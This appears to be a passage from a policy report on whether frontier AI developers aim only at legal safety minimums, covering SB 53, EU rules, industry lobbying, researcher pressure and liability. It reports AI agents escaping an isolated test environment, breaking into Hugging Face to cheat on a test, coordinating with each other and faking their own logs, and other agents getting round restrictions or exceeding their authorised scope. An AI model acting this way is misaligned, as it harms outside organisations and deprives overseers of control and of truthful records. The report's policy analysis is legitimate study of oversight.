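By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their support was conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first or defined what would trigger or end a pause. A dozen companies could plausibly negotiate such an agreement, which thousands of factories could not. But with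 so few companies, one capable company's refusal to join could be enough to make the agreement fail.

### Helping to write the rule

When a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge, legislators have to consult them. CSIS found that largely the same companies, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on every proposal it compared, in Europe and in the American states. In 2025, Anthropic also published its own framework as a model for legislators. The companies' involvement may help explain why the bills that became law were the ones that mirrored industry practice.

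New York's RAISE Act at first required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition, and the signed text left it out. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. After SB 53 passed in its milder form, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it, which CSIS suggests may be a "lock-in effect". A draft federal bill of June 2026 has the same core and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

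Illinois is the exception, because its legislature kept the outside audit. CSIS also describes the process more as coevolution than as industry getting its way. Many of the same academics and campaign groups worked on the different texts, and the companies' own frameworks changed over the same period. With only three state laws and a few bills to compare, nobody can estimate how much industry opposition lowered the final requirements.

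A company can also use its influence to raise the legal minimum. If it already tests its models thoroughly, it gains when the law makes its rivals pay for the same tests. But a law modelled on what companies already do revives the ratchet effect. A paper mill that pollutes less than its permit allows is one of hundreds, so it barely affects the next permit. A leading AI company can reasonably expect a precaution it publishes this year to appear in a bill next year. It has a reason to publish early if it would welcome that rule for its rivals, but if it wants to be free to drop the precaution later, it may take it without publishing it, or not take it at all.

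### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries have tried to hold their members to more than the law required, with very different results. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The loss of public trust and the stricter rules that followed hurt every nuclear operator in the country, including those whose plants were well run. Within the year, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members.

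Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes operators who saw themselves as hostages of one another, since one company's accident could ruin them all. INPO's teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, spent days inside each plant and rated it. INPO kept the ratings from the public but revealed them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed this system with its power to close plants. In 1987, it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after reports that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's top two executives soon left.

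Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, so the drop can't all be credited to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's evidence is stronger on how the peer pressure worked than on how much it improved safety.

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of good practice on safety and pollution. In the early years, members reported their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association didn't expel companies that fell short.

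Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used the federal register of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox conclude that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the shared reputation without making the improvements.

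Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and a disaster with one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But American utilities mostly served separate territories, so a utility could show visiting inspectors from other utilities how its plant ran without losing customers. AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, guard their methods, and might gain business from a rival's accident.

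When it comes to inspection, the AI companies are closer to the early years of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information about threats, but it doesn't send teams to inspect them. All twelve companies in the SaferAI assessment scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Several companies that published no framework still earned some credit in the index for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant has a rough counterpart in the EU, where the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market. The American state laws rely mainly on fines.

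## What changes when the technology moves faster than the rules

A paper mill that discharged exactly its permitted amount of organic waste in 1990 and again in 2004 did roughly the same damage to the river both times. The hazard in industries like this barely changed, so a firm that aimed at the legal minimum stayed about as safe as the regulator had intended. The sixth condition for floor-targeting, that the legal minimum stays fixed or rises only when firms beat it, mattered in those industries because it affected firms' incentives. In AI, it also affects how dangerous a company at the minimum becomes. Models grow more capable every few months, so a company that keeps its safety effort fixed controls less of the danger over time.

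### Eight times the task length in a year

The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 both require companies to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task a model can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold in a year between reviews.

Suppose a company's best model can handle tasks that take a skilled person four hours. In its framework, the company promises to test each new model on ten tasks of that length. A skilled person has to do each task first to establish how long it takes, which adds up to 40 hours of work. A year later, the newest model can handle 32-hour tasks. If the company tests it on ten four-hour tasks, it keeps its promise but learns very little, because the model is likely to pass nearly all of them. To test the model as severely as before,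 the company would need ten 32-hour tasks, or 320 hours of work. A company that aims at the minimum has no reason to do more than the 40 hours its promise requires.

Other estimates of the doubling time differ considerably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019.

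| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | About 17 times |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 8 times |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | About 7 times |
| METR, since 2019 | About 196 days | Between 3 and 4 times |

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its results for the newest models can't show which of these rates still holds. A model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Some dangers may hardly grow, while others may appear suddenly when a model becomes able to get past a particular safeguard. If a company left its safeguards unchanged for a year, they might be adequate for eleven months and badly inadequate in the twelfth.

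### Rules that everyone already passes

A fixed rule can also become too easy to meet, or be too easy from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it had studied in August 2024 already contained capability thresholds, tests to show whether a model was approaching them, and safeguards to apply when it did. SB 53 later required large developers to write about the same three things.

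If a rule required a company to write about topics it had already written about for years, the company would comply whether it planned to stop at the minimum or go far beyond it, so its compliance wouldn't show which it planned to do. Similarly, if a school gave 16-year-olds a maths test written for 10-year-olds, nearly all of them would pass, and the results wouldn't show who would do only just enough to pass a harder one.

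The duty to report serious incidents was even easier to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. A company could therefore meet the duty by reporting nothing. A company can easily exceed the legal minimum on paper while its safeguards fall behind its models, as OpenAI's did that summer.

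### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that the intrusion probably came from its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had been testing their hacking skills, with some of their usual guardrails reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found their own way online and tried to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

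Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Much of this information comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited them to activity from the 18 days between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded, so the public knows much more about the agents' conduct than about OpenAI's.

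SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage) leads to actual harm.
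- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody reported deaths, injuries, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer. But the agents were being tested at the time, so a court would have to decide whether a test of hacking skill counts as one designed to elicit deception. It would also have to decide whether the faked logs showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

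Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. The office later gave Mission Local no indication that it had changed its mind, and a spokesperson said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents that summer, which California's law also didn't cover.

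Technology moving faster than the law is only part of the explanation. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, so legislators had foreseen this kind of danger, but they did not make companies report it unless the consequences were extreme. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in, though he has a stake in that judgement and was running for Congress when he made it.

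Reporting would also have guaranteed less than it seems. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep.

### OpenAI's request for a tougher law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI's opposition is better documented for SB 1047, which its leaders opposed in 2024, than for SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) mentions only OpenAI's "concerns" about SB 53.

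OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

There are reasons to think the request is sincere. The monitoring duty would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It would cost the most for companies that train and test the most models, including OpenAI. A company that wanted to do only the legal minimum would have little reason to ask for a higher minimum.

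But it might have a reason if it expected the Legislature to raise the minimum anyway and wanted to influence how far. The proposed definition is narrow. The conduct must threaten both the other organisation's security and its confidential information, so agents that took over a public website might fall outside it. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Agents that faked their logs but never left OpenAI's systems would not meet the definition either, although the cybersecurity measures might address them. Neither proposal would require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, both of which SB 1047 included.

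The timing also limited what the request could achieve that year. The legislative session closed on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy that day, so a late amendment was possible but unlikely. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI presented the state laws as a possible blueprint for a national standard, which would make the wording of California's law more valuable to any company that helped write it.

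Under the cost model, OpenAI could have wanted both a higher legal minimum and a say in setting it. After the break-in, customers and legislators were asking questions, which gave the company strong reasons to monitor its models more closely. It was already rewriting its safety rules and had paused some training. If it was going to pay for monitoring anyway, a law requiring it would add little to its costs and would make its rivals pay too. This explanation fits the facts better than the idea that OpenAI was aiming at the legal minimum, but it doesn't require OpenAI to be unusually concerned about safety. A better test of what the company wants would be whether it supports rules that go beyond its own request.

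### Who can move the line

After the break-in, Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law has mechanisms for updating it, but they cover only some of its provisions. The table compares these mechanisms with the EU's.

| Rule | Who can change it | How the change happens |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers | The Legislature | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by January 2027 |
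| SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident | The Legislature | No scheduled review |
| A company's own safety framework | The company | It must review the framework at least once a year and may rewrite it at any time |
| The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations | The European Commission | A delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one |
| The Code of Practice | The AI Office, working with companies and experts | A revised code, without amending the AI Act |

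California's scheduled review covers only three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department of Technology can recommend a new compute threshold but can't change the law itself, and the law doesn't require it to consider whether the incident definition has become too narrow. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. By September, the same committee was describing a bill that left such changes to the Legislature, with the department as adviser.

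Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised this arrangement in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the law would be hard to update if Congress copied it. By contrast, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies produce evidence that later rules can build on. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law's choice of disclosure over rigid technical requirements, arguing that disclosure leaves room to experiment.

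But this works only if the evidence reaches the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If developers report only what the law requires, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not appear in that summary. The Carnegie report concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

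Companies can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like, so these are the quickest rules to change. That speed is useful when models improve quickly, but it also lets a company lower its standards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. In September 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement, which outsiders would verify, on the pace of development. They acknowledged that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

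### California's November proposals

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks before his office published its next plans in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. In November, a report by state officials, with advice from four outside experts, recommended going much further. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

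Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation. He helped write the Carnegie report before he joined the company.

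Two of the proposals would change how the legal minimum is updated. Independent organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, so the tests could become harder without a new vote in the Legislature. A company that expected this could not assume that last year's effort would still be enough, although the ratchet effect could discourage it from showing how much more it could do. Officials could also order a model to stop immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Because an order would depend on the danger at the time, having the right documents would not guarantee that a company avoided one. Officials could make mistakes in using this discretion, and the proposal would let developers challenge an order in court.

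None of this is binding until the Legislature passes it. New bills can be introduced from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If a new bill followed SB 53's calendar, it would be signed in September 2027 and take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the Hugging Face break-in. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about twentyfold over those months. The Legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

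## Safety researchers and other reasons to exceed the minimum

Until a legislature raises the legal minimum, a frontier developer will exceed it only for its own reasons for care, which are *b* in the cost model. The fourth condition for floor-targeting is that these reasons are too weak to make a company exceed the minimum. Paper mills often did more than their permits required because of their neighbours and their managers' outlook. A frontier developer has no neighbours who would notice its mistakes directly, but it depends on a small number of researchers, some of whom took the job because they think the technology is dangerous.

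### What researchers can do that a mill's staff could not

Safety staff at a frontier developer help to choose the company's limits and the ways to measure against them. They propose capability thresholds, write tests and interpret unclear results. A mill's environmental manager doesn't choose the discharge limit or invent the way to measure organic waste. If an AI company will add safeguards once it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%, a researcher who raises managers' estimate from 5% to 15% changes the decision without any change in the law.

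Staff can also resign or speak publicly. Few people have their skills, so replacing them is slow, and a researcher who leaves can usually join a rival. Suppose that 0.3 of a company's *b* comes from the wish to keep these staff. If they stopped caring about safety, a company with a *b* of 1.5 would drop to 1.2 and stay above a legal minimum of 1. A company with a *b* of 1.1 would drop to 0.8, and would then do exactly the legal minimum if the penalty for doing less was above 0.02. Staff pressure therefore makes the most difference to whether a company does only the legal minimum when the company is just slightly more careful than the law requires.

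Employees' leverage can also work against caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days. Some of the directors who removed him had long been concerned about AI safety. Many of the employees owned stakes in the company and were about to sell part of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Researchers who worry about safety often have the same financial interest in their employer's growth.

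### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the autumn it had close to 1,400, which one signatory guessed was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

The signatories listed on the statement's website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so signing was hardly an act of defiance. Even so, an unofficial copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. Some may have feared for their careers, though others may have wanted privacy.

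The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, but asked nothing of their own employers. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, did want companies to start designing a joint mechanism voluntarily before the government got involved.

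The letter is good evidence that many staff want a higher standard for the whole industry. It is weaker evidence that they can make their own company do more than the law requires, because it argues that competition prevents companies from doing so.

### Resignations and dismissals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face contributed to his decision, and his resignation drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that he later pledged to donate his equity, so his departure is hard to attribute to money. But he left the company that ranked highest on both of the main safety scorecards, so resignations don't necessarily put the most pressure on the least careful companies.

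The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. Jan Leike, who led work on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like his can make one company more careful and another less so. If safety researchers gather at one or two employers, the industry could have a careful leader and several companies that do only what the law requires.

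Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had recently voiced alarm in public. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

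OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond talking to one outside group and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns, but it didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the cost of replacing well-known researchers didn't stop it from dismissing three at once. The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. If they are right, OpenAI lost some of the internal pressure that might have kept it above the legal minimum.

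### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect employees who talk to an outside research group or post on X, where the three former OpenAI employees published their letter. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

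It is too early to say how often staff have used SB 53's protections, because the attorney general's annual anonymised summaries of staff reports don't start until January 2027. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from warning regulators. Two months earlier, without a court ruling or a new law, press coverage had led OpenAI to drop exit terms that threatened the equity of former staff who criticised the company.

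### Safety professionals in older industries

Other dangerous industries have employed specialists who could object. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it. The engineers understood the hazard but had no power to stop the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

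Nuclear workers have more formal backing than AI researchers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator individually, and federal law has protected nuclear workers who report hazards since 1978. AI researchers have no licence that a regulator could take away and no professional body to support a refusal.

Companies have long employed safety professionals, and managers' outlook clearly mattered at the mills. AI researchers have some different advantages, because they help define what counts as dangerous, rival companies compete to hire them, and a resignation can make national news. So far, the case that they can push their companies further beyond the legal minimum than mill staff could rests mostly on this bargaining position.

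### Expecting stricter laws and trying to prevent them

Some direct evidence exists on why companies do more than AI rules require, but it comes from more ordinary businesses than frontier AI developers. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in the summer of 2023. Most worked in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment, on problems such as biased algorithms, and the study doesn't identify any of their employers as a frontier developer.

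Interviewees gave two reasons for doing more than the law requires. An employee of a large finance company said it already followed rules much stricter than the existing ones because the law might change. An employee of a large entertainment company thought that if companies did nothing voluntarily, the government would impose requirements that might be harder to meet. But a second finance employee said that nobody can predict new rules, so work done early might conflict with them.

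The wish to fend off regulation reverses the ratchet effect, because the firm expects good results to convince the legislature that no law is needed. In the cost model, a firm with *b* = 0.6 gains 0.10 at a floor of 1 and would lose 0.14 if the floor rose to 1.4. If it voluntarily went to 1.2 for one year, its gain that year would be zero. It would therefore give up 0.10 now for a chance to avoid being 0.24 worse off next year, which is worthwhile if its effort cuts the chance of the stricter law by more than about 42 percentage points. If the stricter law would last five years, a cut of about 8 points would be enough.

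In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They used membership as a measure of the threat of stricter regulation. Members might also have put pressure on factories directly, so the study can't fully separate that pressure from the threat of regulation. If fear of new laws was the main cause, firms would have had less reason to keep cutting releases once the threat passed.

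Frontier developers have both reasons to exceed the minimum. Legislators are considering stricter laws, and there are so few companies that each one's conduct can affect what they decide. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, in a second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei set out what he thought legislation should contain and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards it on its own. The reason against is weaker here than in finance. SB 53 and the Code of Practice let a company write its own plan, so an extra precaution is unlikely to break the next rule.

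Fear of a future law can also lead companies to build procedures that do little. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI. It found that expecting regulation was often enough to prompt companies to write policies, hire specialists and set up internal reviews. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Some staff feared that, with too little time and money, their reviews would become box-ticking exercises.

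Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, which Edelman described among American employers. They recommend that regulators focus less on the number of documents and more on making companies show how they acted on the risks they identified. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a close view of the industry and perhaps some sympathy with its complaints about paperwork. They also say frontier developers need more study. Existing studies mostly cover staff with little influence, whom colleagues often treat as an obstacle. Safety researchers at frontier developers do more prestigious work, and some of their research, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product.

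### Reputation and lawsuits

All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned fear of bad publicity as a major motive, while praise seemed to matter little. The same fear led one social media company to keep quiet about its work on responsible AI, in case journalists criticised it. Companies also compete to look responsible, but one interviewee said that "no one agrees on what's enough". A company can therefore earn a good reputation with little effort until something goes wrong.

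Lawsuits can be a stronger reason for care because the damages grow with the harm. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a company that complied negligent. A 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, set out a similar rule for industry custom. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt sensible precautions. A frontier developer that has done everything SB 53 requires can likewise lose in court for leaving out a reasonable precaution, so care beyond the legal minimum still helps protect it.

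A law that shields compliant firms from lawsuits removes this reason for extra care, and in the cost model a complete shield alone brought the careful firm down to the legal minimum. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device bars most claims under state law that its design was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court refused to give drug makers similar protection for their approved labels. A device maker therefore has less legal reason to adopt a safer design after approval than a drug maker has to strengthen a warning.

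At least federal experts examine a high-risk device before its maker gets the shield. A firm that wanted to do the minimum would much prefer a shield it could earn by publishing documents. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed something close to this in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have protected AI developers that published technical documentation from lawsuits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals made with the developers' tools.

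The main AI laws don't go that far. SB 53, whose wording the other two state laws largely share, doesn't excuse a compliant developer from claims by people it has harmed. Following the EU's Code of Practice doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits either. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software put on the market after 9 December 2026, accept legal compliance as a defence only when complying with the law caused the defect. It's still unclear how much a developer would have to pay for damage done by its AI agents, because courts have decided very little about it.

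Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Wang and colleagues' interviewees worried about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. An internal test that revealed a danger could become evidence against the company. A company that ran no test would have no such results to hand over, though a court might hold the lack of testing against it.

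### Pauses, a shelved model and promises to outsiders

In 2026, frontier developers took several costly steps that no statute clearly required. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and September reports by the Press Trust of India, Reuters and the news agency ANI. Some of the steps affected reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

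| Date | What the company did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the models it was preparing to deploy for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking skill and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests |
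| 12 September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it | A summer of incidents, and Coxon's resignation |
| September | OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training had got round its internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

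Other interruptions that year came from the government, so they don't count as going beyond the law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

The August pauses are weak evidence of a lasting willingness to do more than the minimum. A company whose agents had just attacked an outside organisation risked lawsuits and perhaps prosecution if it carried on unchanged. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also called for safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, and the company said in early August that it couldn't rule out that its next model would reach that level. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the pauses may have been partly an effort to comply with the law.

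OpenAI's September pause was broader and presumably cost more. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It had detected and stopped the incident that prompted the pause itself, and nobody had sued or fined it over the incident. Still, it was responding to a failure of its own controls, much as mills cut their discharges after a fine. The mills' response shows that such a reaction can be real and measurable. We don't yet know whether AI companies will keep taking extra care once the attention fades.

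The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in the table. OpenAI found in internal tests that the agent exceeded its instructions, and the state laws would have allowed the release as long as the company followed its framework and published its report. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for within weeks. But such an agent is also a poor product, and a second public incident so soon after the first would have been very damaging. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its next flagship lasted only weeks.

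A decision made before any incident is better evidence of a company's ordinary motives than one made afterward. Anthropic's choice in April to withhold Mythos from general release was one such decision, although the Code of Practice may already have encouraged the same choice.

### From employee-like access to four assessors

The pledge on outside evaluators can be compared with what OpenAI then did. In September, Altman said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's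 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will examine models while they train, though mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and source code where their work requires it, which is considerably more access than outside testers usually get but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The October dismissals may also make staff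 reluctant to have those conversations.

OpenAI described the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies had signed with President Trump on 29 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to create it, while ITPro thinks political pressure forced the company to act. OpenAI announced the programme in the same week that California sued it.

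OpenAI made a demanding promise, a weaker official standard, the Accord, appeared 17 days later, and the company then measured itself by the Accord. This is the closest thing in the 2026 record to a company falling back to a minimum. The Accord isn't a law, so the case doesn't prove that a legal minimum would have the same effect. OpenAI may also have found that full access was hard to arrange safely in two months. It says there are no agreed standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The Code of Practice already requires signatories to use outside evaluators for some models, but no law in force requires companies to embed them. Illinois's annual audit won't begin until 2028, and until then OpenAI can widen or narrow most of this access as it chooses.

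## The early record under the EU rules for general-purpose AI

The EU has the longest record because its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Some of what companies have done since then falls below the legal minimum, some meets it, and a little exceeds it. Almost nothing about safety is public.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

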